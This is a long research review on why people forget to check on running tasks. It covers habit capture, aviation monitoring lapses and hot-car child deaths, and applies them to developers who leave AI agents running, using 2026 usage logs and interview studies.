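People can also lose track of a task without a distinct interruption, when another task gradually takes up all their attention. Psychologists call this absorption or "cognitive tunneling". In a 1998 experiment by Kvavilashvili, people reading a story aloud had to replace one word with another each time it came up. Although practice should have helped, they did worse towards the end, apparently because they had become caught up in the plot.

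The closest cockpit parallel to a running agent is a fuel transfer, which pilots can forget to monitor while they do other work. Nothing prompts pilots to check a transfer while it is going well, but it becomes a problem if nobody comes back to it. The other work differs each time, so pilots can't make switching between the two tasks automatic through practice. *The Story of Multitasking* (Barshi, 2018) lists an incident in which a crew forgot to stop a transfer and an engine cut out.

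A fuel problem on a Qantas flight from Perth to Adelaide in October 2021 shows that a late warning may not be enough. According to *Diversion due to fuel imbalance and engine shutdown* (2024), by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, a valve stayed open after a fuel transfer on the ground. Just after the Boeing 737 reached cruising altitude, the pilots got a warning that the tanks held unequal amounts of fuel, and in response they shut down an engine unnecessarily. The warning drew them back to the fuel, but they still had to work out what had happened while their attention was elsewhere.

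Pilots also neglect monitoring when they have time for it. In a flight simulator study that Dismukes describes in his 2007 chapter, pilots looked outside much more often once aircraft on possible collision courses began to appear. Within minutes of the last one, they were looking out almost as rarely as before. Dismukes suspects that it is hard to keep a monitoring task in mind when each look reveals nothing. If he is right, people with reliable agents may have the same difficulty, since most of their checks will also find nothing wrong. But the pilots may have chosen to look less because they judged that the danger had passed, rather than forgotten to look.

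Experience gives only limited protection. Dismukes and his colleagues looked for memory errors in a fifth of the reports that airline pilots submitted to a US safety database over 12 months. Of the 75 reports with a clearly identifiable memory error, 74 involved forgetting to do something and one involved forgetting a piece of information. Pilots choose what to report, partly to gain immunity from penalties, so the proportion may be different on actual flights. Serious lapses are also rare. One of the researchers observed 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit and saw too few errors to analyse. Barshi, too, says that pilots usually manage competing tasks "just fine".

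The developer is worse off than the pilots in several ways. The pilots stay in the cockpit with the fuel gauges, and have a colleague and written procedures as backup. The developer may be in another room, and nobody else may know that her agent is running. A fuel gauge also shows directly whether the tanks are level, while an agent's progress page may look normal after the agent has deleted the wrong customer records. She also has less reason to keep checking, because she has far less to lose. But an agent usually stops and sends a message when it has finished, whereas the fuel keeps flowing until a pilot intervenes.

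With several agents, each check interrupts other work. Suppose the developer is correcting one agent when a second asks a question. She answers it, notices that a third has failed, and starts to fix that. She must then remember to go back to the first, though she may not have formed an explicit intention to do so. Dismukes and Nowinski suggest that pilots deal with a similar problem by learning rules of thumb, such as entering only a few items into the flight computer before looking up. This turns a time-based intention into an event-based one, but Dismukes and Nowinski doubt that it is very reliable. A developer who hits an unexpected bug may forget both the rule and the other agents.

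A laboratory task by Craik and Bialystok resembles this situation. People cooked five breakfast foods on a computer, starting and stopping each so that all were ready together, while they also set a table. Older adults generally did worse than younger ones, but strong cues about the state of each food could prevent the difference. Agents are less predictable than the foods in how long they take, and they can misinterpret instructions. The result still suggests that people can track several processes more easily when they can see the state of each one, although an agent's status would have to show more than "working".

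## Can a familiar routine displace the intention to check?

People can miss a check because they are following their usual routine, as well as when a meeting or phone call gives them something new to do. Suppose the developer shuts her laptop at 6 every evening and goes home. On Thursday afternoon she starts an agent on a job that will run into the night, and she plans to look at it just before she leaves. At 6, thinking about her train, she saves her files, shuts the lid and walks out without checking the agent. This is habit capture, in which someone follows a familiar routine instead of doing the different thing they intended.

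### How a routine takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) explains capture using his drive home from the university. His theory divides a skilled action into smaller parts, each with its own "schema", or stored know-how. Deciding to go home activates the schemas for following the route, braking and so on. Each schema then starts by itself when the situation matches its trigger closely enough, and the more active a schema is, the less exact the match has to be. Norman can therefore talk to a passenger or think about something else for most of the way.

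Suppose he wants to go to the fish store, which is on almost the same route. He needs a new schema only for the point where the two routes part. If that schema isn't active enough when he reaches that point, the usual ones continue and he arrives home without the fish. He warns, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior."

One person in Norman's collection was counting photocopies after playing a lot of cards, and went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King". A person in the psychologist James Reason's collection set out to fetch the car but passed through the back porch and stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket. Reason thought that people were more likely to slip into a routine by mistake if they had used it often and recently.

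A person's attention has to be elsewhere when the two sequences diverge, and familiar activities make that likely. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) asked people to record every hour what they were doing and thinking. People tended to think about something else during activities they did almost daily in the same setting, and more often thought about the activity itself when it was less familiar.

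People who notice the slip don't always correct it. Dismukes describes a professor who set out to buy milk one Sunday, let her mind wander and found herself arriving at the university. She picked up some papers and decided to get the milk on the way home, then forgot it again. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on anyway while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do. A habit can therefore capture an action even when the person still remembers the intention.

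### What collections of slips can show

Norman examined about 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection. The rest came from Reason's work, a book, official accident reports and an older collection of pilot errors. From his own collection, he analysed only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately, if possible noting what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered. Reason had volunteers keep diaries. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* repeated his study with 189 people, who recorded an average of 6.4 slips each in a week. That average includes all kinds of slips, not just capture slips.

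These records are good evidence that capture happens, and they show what it looks like. We can't use them to estimate how likely it is on a given occasion, because people don't record the times they remembered what they intended to do. The categories also overlap. Norman mentions a person who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in", which might have been a habit taking over or a misreading of the situation.

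The records probably miss many of the slips that matter most for checking on agents. People record only the slips they notice, and Norman points out that a failure to act is harder to notice than a wrong action. Someone who goes upstairs to change for dinner and ends up in bed will soon realise the mistake, but the developer on her train has shut her laptop as she does every day, and nothing around her looks wrong.

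### Pressing the usual key

Psychologists have found it hard to create habits in the laboratory. According to *Action Slips in Food Choices*, de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that all five of their attempts to make people's behaviour habitual through extra training had failed. Two of those attempts repeated an experiment that had seemed to work. Simulations of air traffic control avoid part of the problem because the job consists of routine actions that people repeat many times.

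In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), students managed a simulated sector of airspace. Each aircraft flashed when it left the sector, and the students had to click on it and press H. They typically did this 13 times in a five-minute trial. Once per trial, a message told them to press an arrow key instead of H for one aircraft. That aircraft flashed 37, 77 or 117 seconds later.

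The 70 students in the analysis failed to respond to the special aircraft on only 0.56% of trials. When they forgot the instruction, they nearly always pressed H, and they did so more often after a longer wait. A 27-second interruption, during which they managed a different sector, made no difference, although 70% of them thought it had made handling the special aircraft harder than any other task. While they had an instruction to remember, they prevented 82% of conflicts between aircraft, compared with 88% at other times. This suggests that remembering took some of their attention and that they were not simply careless about the instruction.

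In an earlier simulation, by contrast, Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001) found that people made no more errors when they had to wait three or five minutes instead of one. Directing more aircraft increased errors, and so did repeating a spoken text aloud, presumably because this stopped people from rehearsing the instruction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that participants in that study had several special instructions at once, and that each new one may have reminded them of the others.

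Pressing H for the special aircraft looks like capture, but a student who had forgotten the message would also press H, because a flashing aircraft requires some response. The effect of delay suggests that memory faded, since the H routine was hardly any stronger after two minutes than after 37 seconds. In Norman's theory, capture and fading memory can both play a part, because a routine takes over most easily when the intention to depart from it has weakened. To find out how much the routine contributes to the error, researchers would have to compare people departing from a strong routine with people departing from a weak one after the same wait. Wilson and colleagues varied the wait and the interruption, but not the strength of the routine.

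### Diamond's account of forgotten children

The best-known use of habit to explain a serious lapse concerns parents who drive to work and unknowingly leave a child in the car. Diamond (2019), in *When a child dies of heatstroke*, explains it as a competition between brain systems:

1. Before the drive, areas in the frontal and parietal cortex form the plan to stop at day care. The hippocampus, which is essential for conscious memories, stores the fact that the child is in the car today.
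2. On the road, the basal ganglia, a set of structures that handle habits and skills, guide the familiar drive to work. The driver thinks about other things and loses awareness of the child, and with it the plan to stop.
3. A cue, such as a sound from the back seat, can bring the plan back. Without one, the driver goes straight to work.
4. The driver assumes that the child is at day care. This assumption becomes a false memory, so the driver has no reason to go back to the car.

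Researchers have measured parts of this process, but not in drivers who forgot a child. Brain scans during laboratory tasks have shown more activity in the basal ganglia together with less in the hippocampus, and rodent studies have found that the two systems compete. For the last step, Diamond relies on experiments in which people study a list of words such as "nurse" and "hospital". Many later remember seeing "doctor", which was not on the list.

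In *Cognitive and Neurobiological Perspectives on Why Parents Lose Awareness of Children*, Diamond hypothesizes that these systems competed in the same way during the fatal drives, based on interviews, police and media reports, and his work as an expert witness. Drivers can't tell from memory what their basal ganglia were doing. They also give their accounts after a death, sometimes while facing prosecution.

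The cases also lack a comparison group. Many parents must have made the same drive, just as tired and distracted, and stopped at day care as planned. Without knowing how many, we can't tell from the cases how much a familiar route raises the risk. Diamond lists six contributing factors, including habit, lack of sleep, stress and the absence of a reminder, and argues that a single one has sometimes been enough. This makes his account hard to test, since almost any case will include at least one. In the case he describes at greatest length, the child's bag and seat were not in their usual places, so missing cues might explain the lapse just as well as habit.

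Diamond calls the account a hypothesis, though he describes the evidence for separate conscious and non-conscious systems as "incontrovertible". Even if both systems exist, competition between them may not have caused a particular lapse. Norman's simpler explanation is enough to predict that a driver who isn't thinking about the turn will probably go to work, and it doesn't depend on which parts of the brain are involved.

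### Does stress strengthen habits?

Diamond also argues that stress shifts control towards habit. If so, the developer's routine would be most likely to displace the intention to check just before a deadline. *Stress prompts habit behavior in humans* (2009) strongly influenced this idea. In that study, Schwabe and Wolf stressed some participants before teaching them two actions that earned different foods. In a 2010 follow-up, participants learned which choices would bring them chocolate milk and which would bring orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Unstressed people made less effort to get the drink that matched what they had just eaten, but stressed people kept choosing both equally. Schwabe and Wolf concluded that stressed people were acting out of habit, regardless of what they now wanted.

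Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* | Two exact repeats of the original experiments | Inconclusive: even unstressed people worked equally for both foods |
| Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress* | Similar experiment, but made one drink taste bad; 68 people in the analysis | Stressed people still took account of what they wanted |
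| *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* | Two experiments with different sources of stress | Stressed people followed trained responses no more than others did |

Buabang and colleagues offer another explanation for the 2010 result. Stressed people may have kept choosing a drink they were full of because they hoped it would make them feel better, in which case they were pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. Still, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* cites nine papers with positive findings for the stress effect, four of them with Schwabe as first author. The effect may also be limited to some people, since *Stress-induced reliance on habitual behavior is moderated by cortisol reactivity* links it to how much of the stress hormone cortisol a person releases.

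Whatever the outcome of that dispute, working for chocolate milk after eating too much pudding is very different from closing a laptop without checking an agent. The diary study of 189 people is closer to everyday life, and it found no correlation between how stressed people felt and how many slips they recorded, though stressed people may have been worse at keeping diaries. Stress could also harm memory for intentions directly, as Diamond argues, without strengthening habits. For now, there is little reason to expect a deadline to make capture in particular more likely.

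### When capture explains a missed check

The participants in these studies drove cars, made tea and directed simulated aircraft, so the results apply to agents only by analogy. The Thursday example fits the results well. The developer has a strong routine for leaving work, and it begins the same way whether or not an agent is running. When she needs to depart from that routine, she is thinking about her train, and an agent that is still working may display nothing that reminds her to check. She is also about to leave the building, and Diamond cites a diary study in which people most often failed to carry out their intentions while moving from one place to another, especially when they were preoccupied.

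The developer may have learned to shut her laptop at 6 long before she used agents, when her work stopped as soon as she did. If she starts running agents overnight every day, checking them may become part of leaving, and capture should become less of a problem. But she could then go home wrongly believing she had already checked, because one evening's check is hard to tell from another's. Dismukes mentions that people sometimes can't remember whether they have taken a regular medicine.

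An agent's permission requests match the air traffic experiment even more closely. Suppose the developer has approved dozens of harmless requests this week but intends to refuse any that would overwrite the original customer file. When such a request arrives, it looks like all the others, and she presses the usual key to approve it. She still meant to refuse this one, so her error differs from growing careless about requests in general. It also differs from a missed check, because she did look at the request.

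Capture explains much less about why the developer misses the 5 pm check during a meeting. She is listening and talking, not carrying out a fixed sequence of actions that once included turning to the agent. If she never thinks of the check, ordinary forgetting is enough to explain the miss. The same is true when a colleague interrupts a check, or when she loses track of one while switching between several agents, because the work around the check is different each time.

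A routine can also fail when something interrupts it. A developer who checks her agents every morning over coffee may never form a separate intention to check them. The Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember* notes that intentions in habitual tasks are often implicit, and that disruptions make people skip steps. If an early call replaces the coffee, she may skip the check too. Dismukes describes an airline crew who set the wing flaps for take-off, taxied back to have a fault repaired, and then took off without setting them again. The aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. The crew had missed the step after a break in their usual sequence, without a stronger habit displacing it.

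Records of when people close their laptops and when they check their agents could help show whether missed checks come from capture by a routine or from ordinary forgetting. If capture matters, missed checks should cluster around routine actions such as leaving work, and people with regular hours should miss more of them than people whose days vary. If ordinary forgetting matters more, misses should depend mainly on the length of the wait and whether anything reminds people to check, however regular their hours. Most checks on an agent that runs for an hour or two fall in the middle of varied work, so ordinary forgetting is the more likely cause of misses there. Capture is more plausible at the end of the day or week, when a developer who misses a check may not see the agent again until the next morning or Monday.

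## What do hot-car deaths show about forgetting something that matters?

People can forget something even when a great deal is at stake. The best-known evidence is the record of children who died of heatstroke after an adult forgot them in a parked car. People might forget an agent that produces a monthly report because the report doesn't matter much to them, but these deaths suggest that higher stakes may not be enough to make them remember.

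### Who counts the deaths

Jan Null, a meteorologist at San Jose State University, has counted 1,071 hot-car deaths of children in the United States from 1998 to 10 November 2026, including 35 in 2025 and 26 so far in 2026 (*Heatstroke Deaths of Children in Vehicles*, 2026). The average is 37 a year, with a low of 23 in 2021 and a high of 53 in both 2018 and 2019. The nonprofit Kids and Car Safety has counted at least 1,199 deaths since 1990, and at least 7,500 children who survived with injuries (*2026 Child Hot Car Deaths*, 2026).

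Both counts depend mainly on news reports. For *Pediatric Heatstroke by the Numbers* (2025), Null searched online news, then filled gaps from newspaper archives, courts, police and coroners. He considers his totals conservative because some deaths never reach the news. Official figures are even lower. One federal estimate, based on death certificates, was 19 deaths a year over a three-year period in which Null documented 112, or about 37 a year. The federal count misses deaths whose certificates give the cause as an unspecified fever or as neglect, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Child deaths in hot cars* (2017).

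Of 1,041 deaths up to the end of 2025, Null attributes 551 to a caregiver who forgot the child and 228 to one who knowingly left the child in the car. Another 248 children climbed in by themselves, and the circumstances of the other 14 deaths are unknown.

Three other studies allow a comparison. *NHTSA Special Crash Investigations* (Wiacek, Firey and Herrera, 2022), conducted for the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, examined the 52 deaths from 2019 that Null had listed by September 2020. *Pediatric vehicular heatstroke* (Chandler, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023) used reports from child death review teams, which can consult police, medical and child protection records. *Pediatric Heatstroke Fatalities Caused by Being Left in Motor Vehicles* (Hammett, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) analysed Kids and Car Safety's cases but left out children who had climbed in on their own.

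| Record | Size | Forgotten or unknowingly left | Knowingly left | Climbed in | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null, 1998–2025 | 1,041 deaths | 53% | 22% | 24% | 1% |
| Wiacek and colleagues, 2019 | 52 deaths | 56% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Chandler and colleagues, 2005–2019 | 296 deaths | 48% | 28%, including some whose intent is unclear | 14% | 11% |
| Hammett and colleagues, 1990–2016 | 541 cases | 78% | 17% | Excluded | 5% |

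These records cover many of the same deaths, and three of them started from news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent records would be. Only the review teams used a separate source, and they also attributed about half the deaths to adults who didn't know the child was still in the car.

### The missed stop at day care

Null links 45% of the deaths of forgotten children to a missed drop-off at child care. In the 2019 cases, adults forgot 29 children in 28 incidents, and in 16 of those incidents the child was supposed to go to day care. Two of the 16 involved day-care centres' own vans, whose drivers did not make sure that every child had got out.

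People most often blame a change of routine. Investigators could classify the routine in 23 of the 28 incidents that Wiacek and colleagues studied, and it had changed in 12 of them. Eight involved an unusual day or trip, and in the other four a father was doing a day-care run that someone else normally did. The remaining 11 happened on an ordinary day.

The routine had changed in 12 of the 23 cases, but the effect on risk depends on how often routines change when nothing goes wrong. If one drive in ten departs from the usual routine, these figures would make such a drive about ten times as risky as an ordinary one, but if half of all drives do, the risk would be almost the same. One in ten seems closer for a daily run to day care, so a changed routine probably does raise the risk. The other 11 cases are hard to explain by habit alone, as Diamond does, because the stop was presumably part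 of the routine on those days.

In at least seven of the 28 incidents, the driver had already dropped somebody else off, such as an older child at school or a wife at work. Finishing one drop-off may make a driver feel that the job is done. In three other incidents, two adults were present and each thought the other had taken the child indoors.

It is harder to show how much a child's silence contributes. Forgotten children averaged 19 months old in Null's data, compared with 47 months for those who climbed in, and a 19-month-old can't say that the car has missed a turning. Hammett and colleagues suggest that rear-facing seats make it hard to see a sleeping child. According to Kids and Car Safety's *Hot Car Fact Sheets*, an occupied rear-facing seat looks no different to the driver from an empty one. But of the 27 children who were strapped into a seat of known type in 2019, 15 were facing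 forwards. That number includes some who were left knowingly, but it suggests that seat direction is at most part of the explanation. Three of the children left unknowingly on Kids and Car Safety's 2026 list were five or six years old.

Going back to the car does not always remind the adult either. In one of the 2019 cases, a father took his wife to work, missed the day-care stop and parked at home for about two and a half hours. He then drove to several other places, including a car dealership, and found the child only when he was at a car wash. The child was behind him throughout those drives, but evidently nothing he saw or heard reminded him.

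### Italy and Brazil

The American lists cover children who died. Two small studies from other countries also include children who survived, and their findings about forgetting are quite different.

*Children left unattended in parked vehicles* (Ferrara, Vena and colleagues, 2013) identified 16 children left in vehicles between May 2011 and August 2012 by searching Italian news. Adults had left 12 of them on purpose and forgotten three, and the intention was unclear for the other one. Parents who left children deliberately had gone shopping, to a party or to play slot machines, mostly for 20 minutes to two hours, and none of those children is known to have died. Two children died after their fathers forgot them and went to work, one for three hours and the other for six. The third forgotten child was left by a school bus driver and survived three hours.

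In Brazil, Costa and Grundstein (2016), in *An Analysis of Children Left Unattended in Parked Motor Vehicles in Brazil*, found news of 31 cases between 2006 and 2015:

| Outcome | Cases | Forgotten | Left on purpose | Average time in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child died | 21 | 18 (86%) | 2 (10%) | About 5 hours |
| Child survived | 10 | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | About 2 hours |

Twelve of the 18 children who died after an adult forgot them should have been dropped off at day care.

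These numbers are tiny, and a parent who leaves a sleeping child outside a shop for ten minutes rarely makes the news unless something goes wrong. But both studies had similar results, which makes sense because someone who leaves a child on purpose knows the child is there and usually means to come back soon. Someone who has forgotten has no plan to come back, so the lapse lasts until something reminds them or another person notices.

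About half of the children who died in hot cars in the United States had been forgotten, but forgetting probably accounts for a much smaller share of all the times a child is alone in a car. Forgetting should also account for more of the harm from unattended agents than its frequency suggests. A developer who decides to leave an agent alone until after lunch has chosen a time to look at it, while one who forgets may leave it for the rest of the day.

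### What the deaths can prove

The record of hot-car deaths establishes that people can forget what matters most to them. One well-documented case would be enough, and Null lists 551. Some of those may be wrong, but the claim would hold even if most of them were. Intoxication doesn't explain the 2019 cases, since none of the reports on forgotten children indicated that the caregiver was suspected of being under the influence of alcohol.

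These cases are less puzzling because people can care about someone without constantly thinking about them. A parent loves a child all day, but spends much of the day thinking about traffic, work or what to cook. Parents also don't usually tell themselves on each drive to remember that the child is in the back. They leave that intention implicit in the trip, just as people interrupted at work don't usually tell themselves to resume what they were doing.

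People often go further and say that this could happen to anybody, but some may be more at risk than others. Kids and Car Safety mentions a teacher, a dentist, a police officer and a rocket scientist among those who have unknowingly left a child, which shows that the group is varied but not that everyone in it runs the same risk. Chandler and colleagues conclude that such deaths are "pervasive", partly because the age and sex of the supervising adult made no independent difference in their analysis. But they compared children whom adults had left with children who had climbed in, and all of them had died. To find out which parents are more likely to forget, they would have needed to include parents whose children came to no harm.

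Importance may still offer some protection against forgetting. Parents may forget their children far less often than they forget a phone or a dental appointment, but we can't tell whether they do from a list of failures.

### A rough rate

To turn deaths into a rate, we need the number of times adults drove with a small child and nothing went wrong. No record gives that number directly, but we can estimate it from travel surveys. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Daily Passenger Travel*, children under five made an average of 3.2 trips a day in 2001, and people of all ages made 87% of their trips in personal vehicles. Americans of all ages averaged 4.1 trips a day in 2001 but only 2.1 in 2022, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Mobility Trends*. So the table shows the calculation with both 3.2 trips a day and half that number. It assumes 19 million children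 under five and uses Null's average of about 20 deaths of forgotten children a year.

| | 2001 travel | Half as much travel |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per child per day | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Car trips per child per year | About 1,020 | About 510 |
| Car trips by all children under five per year | 19 billion | 10 billion |
| Trips for each forgotten child who died | About 1 billion | About 500 million |

Roughly one car trip in 500 million to one in a billion ends with a child dying because an adult forgot them in the car. That estimate counts all car trips, including many in January or after dark, when a child could not have died from heat, so the risk on a summer morning's drive to work is higher, though still remote.

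The number of deaths does not measure how often people forget. It leaves out drivers who forget a child but remember within a minute, and those who forget for an hour on a cool day. Researchers are still working out how to count children who were injured but survived. *Pediatric Vehicular Hyperthermia Injury* (2025), from a US transport safety centre, examines whether anyone could collect that data.

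Surveys of parents give an idea of how many lapses are missing from counts of deaths. In 2014 the charity Safe Kids Worldwide commissioned an online poll of 1,000 parents and caregivers who drove children aged six or under. Its *New Study* (2014) reports that 14% had left a child alone in a parked car, and The Hill's *Poll* adds that 11% had done so because they forgot the child was there. In a survey by another charity, Kars4Kids, almost 5% of parents admitted to having forgotten a child in a car.

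If each of those parents forgot once in three years of driving a child around, the two travel figures in the table imply one lapse in every 14,000 to 60,000 trips. For each forgotten child who died, there would have been very roughly 17,000 to 36,000 unrecorded lapses. The three years are a guess, and some parents may have forgotten more than once, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Even then, lapses would still far outnumber deaths, which means that most people who forget a child remember in time or are lucky with the weather.

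The surveys also have problems. Parents may not want to admit forgetting a child, or may count a lapse of a few seconds. The Columbian's *Kids and hot cars don't mix* reports that nearly 25% of parents with children aged three or younger had forgotten one, more than twice the figure for all parents in the poll. This is hard to believe, because parents of older children once had young children too and should be at least as likely to have forgotten one at some point. Either they no longer remember or respondents understood the question in different ways.

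Popsugar's *Survey on Leaving Kids in Hot Cars* reports that only 16% of the 2,500 parents Kars4Kids surveyed were concerned that they might leave a child in a hot car. The other 84% are right about any single trip, but people who are sure they will remember have little reason to arrange a reminder. The same is true of a developer who feels certain that she will check her agent at 5 pm.

### Deciding afterwards who forgot

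All of these figures depend on somebody judging, after a death, what an adult knew at the time. The adult is often the only witness, so one who really forgot may be unable to prove it. Adults who left a child on purpose also have a strong reason to claim they forgot.

The evidence is often thin. Null takes the circumstances from media reports. The NHTSA investigators worked remotely, usually months later, and obtained police or incident reports for only 28 of the 50 incidents. For the rest, they relied on interviews, news reports and documents such as death certificates. They left 8% of the deaths unclassified, and Chandler and colleagues could not tell how 10.5% of the children in their data came to be in the car. In Null's list, the figure is only 1%. Some of the difference arises because the review teams' notes sometimes lacked detail, but Null probably lists some uncertain cases as settled.

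Arrests and prosecutions don't settle whether the adult knew the child was in the car, because prosecutors can also charge people with negligence. At least three of the entries that Kids and Car Safety lists as "unknowingly left" in 2026 link to news of an arrest. For a death in Florida on 7 November, the list at first gave the circumstances as unknown, and within three days *Florida leads the nation in children dying in hot cars* (Miller, 2026) reported an arrest.

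Prosecutors also treat similar cases differently. In the 2019 incidents that investigators classified as forgetting, prosecutors charged nine of 32 caregivers. Where the outcome is known, they charged six of 12 women and three of 15 men. These numbers are too small to establish a bias, but they are a reason not to use charges as a measure of what someone remembered.

How these deaths are classified also depends on the question asked. Death certificates listed 80% of the deaths that Chandler and colleagues studied as accidents and 12% as homicides. Review teams were asked whether abuse, neglect, poor supervision or exposure to hazards had caused or contributed to the death, and they answered "yes" or "probably" in 83% of cases. These results don't conflict, because an accident can still involve poor supervision, but neither shows whether the adult forgot.

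Incidents that correctly share a label can still involve different kinds of failure. In the three incidents where each adult thought the other had the child, the adults may not have forgotten an intention, because each believed there was nothing left to do. Two developers who share an agent can fail in the same way if each assumes the other is watching it. This would not count as a missed check, which requires that someone intended to look, but the agent would still be unattended.

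### How far the comparison with agents goes

Like a sleeping child, an agent that has misread its instructions gives no sign that anything is wrong. The person in charge is somewhere else, perhaps a parent at the office or a developer in a meeting about next year's budget, and little there reminds them of the back seat or the customer records.

In both cases, a later return can mean more harm. Hammett and colleagues cite a simulation in which an infant in a hot car in summer reached a dangerous temperature within 20 minutes and died after about two hours. In the cases they studied, someone found the child after almost five hours on average. Harm from an agent can happen all at once, while heat builds up steadily. The developer's agent might delete the wrong records in a second at ten past four, then do nothing worse until it starts on the reports. She can probably restore the records from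 a backup, and a bad report won't ruin her company.

The stakes are therefore far lower in most work with agents, and people launch agents much more often than parents forget children. Suppose the developer plans three checks on each of 250 working days, or 750 a year. If she forgot them as rarely as the surveyed parents seem to forget a child, she would miss one every 19 to 80 years. If she forgot as often as people asked to make a telephone call a week later, with an hour's grace, she would miss about 150 a year. Her real rate is probably much closer to the second figure. Parents normally take a child out as soon as they park, when the child is a metre away and often making noise, whereas she has to remember something out of sight after an hour of other work.

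Agents also have a large advantage over a child too young to talk, because they can send messages. Even an agent that has misunderstood its task will normally send a message when it finishes, so the developer's lapse will end at about 6 pm if she notices it. The hot-car cases more closely resemble agents that have no finishing point, such as one that answers customers' emails until someone turns it off. If such an agent starts promising refunds the company doesn't owe, its owner will get no final message, and the mistake may continue until a customer or colleague happens to mention it.

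## Do people who launch agents come back to look?

Telephone calls and parked cars are only indirect evidence of how often the developer would miss her 5 pm check. More direct evidence appeared in 2026, when companies published figures from their own usage logs and researchers interviewed, surveyed and observed people who work with agents. The logs cover enormous numbers of sessions but record only what people did, whereas some participants in the other, much smaller studies could explain why they had or hadn't checked on their agents.

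### How long agents work alone

Most agents stop before their users have time to forget them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users were also growing more trusting and setting more ambitious tasks. After mid-January it fell somewhat. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to smaller tasks at work.

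At the average rate of one turn in 1,000, a developer who gives Claude Code 50 instructions a day would start a turn of more than 45 minutes about once a month. Developers who like to hand over big jobs would start such turns much more often.

Anthropic's newer *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes, across about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. The analysis leaves out runs with no person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and are probably the ones people are most likely to leave unattended. In a separate economic report, Anthropic (2026) describes long-running tasks as a growing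 part of how people use Claude.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), total agent running time in its research organisation was below total human working time before June. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours per person per day. That could mean about three agents per researcher running throughout office hours, or one running around the clock, mostly outside the researcher's working hours.

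Usage also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. A growing number of researchers had four or more agents running at once, but the count uses each day's peak and includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts itself. A researcher with four agents may therefore have launched only one and planned only one check. OpenAI's staff also build these tools, so other workplaces may be well behind in using them.

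### What people do while they wait

People often turn to something else even when the wait is short. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, logged where 16 people turned their attention while an agent built a small web tool or generated video clips. Participants using the ordinary interface left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. The median wait was 76 seconds. One participant texted a partner, shopped for a gift and caught up on email, and another answered a manager's questions. The researchers encouraged participants to wait as they normally would, but the participants were sharing their screens and thinking aloud, so they may have strayed less than usual.

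Pu and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and ten said they often watched the agent, so at least nine did both. One participant said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", which makes it hard to plan when to check. The same person described opening Twitter during a wait and staying on it longer than intended, and reported missing the end of a run "all the time", even while watching for it.

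Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live, so they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. But developers will notice a long run only if they are keeping track of the time, and many mistakes, such as the 4 pm developer's agent deleting the wrong customers, wouldn't slow an agent down.

These developers also had a good reason not to check in the middle of a run. One said that an agent that had gone wrong "doesn't get back on track" when given better information, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If a check usually ends in a restart, a developer may prefer to wait and review the finished work, which was the form of oversight these developers talked about most. Waiting until the end is a worse choice for a job that could do damage along the way, though, and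 one developer found that agents start "doing random things" after half an hour or an hour.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group how they oversee agents. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The figures below appear to be based on the 107 respondents who continued to the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

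| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

The first and fourth answers add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people must have chosen both. They could do so consistently because people can watch one agent closely and leave another alone. One interviewee was comfortable leaving an agent to write tests inside a single folder. Of the survey respondents, 70.1% paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% paid less once an agent had proved reliable. Deadlines also mattered. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

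The survey doesn't show how often people do any of these things. Someone who stopped an agent once and someone who stops one every day could both tick the first box. Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

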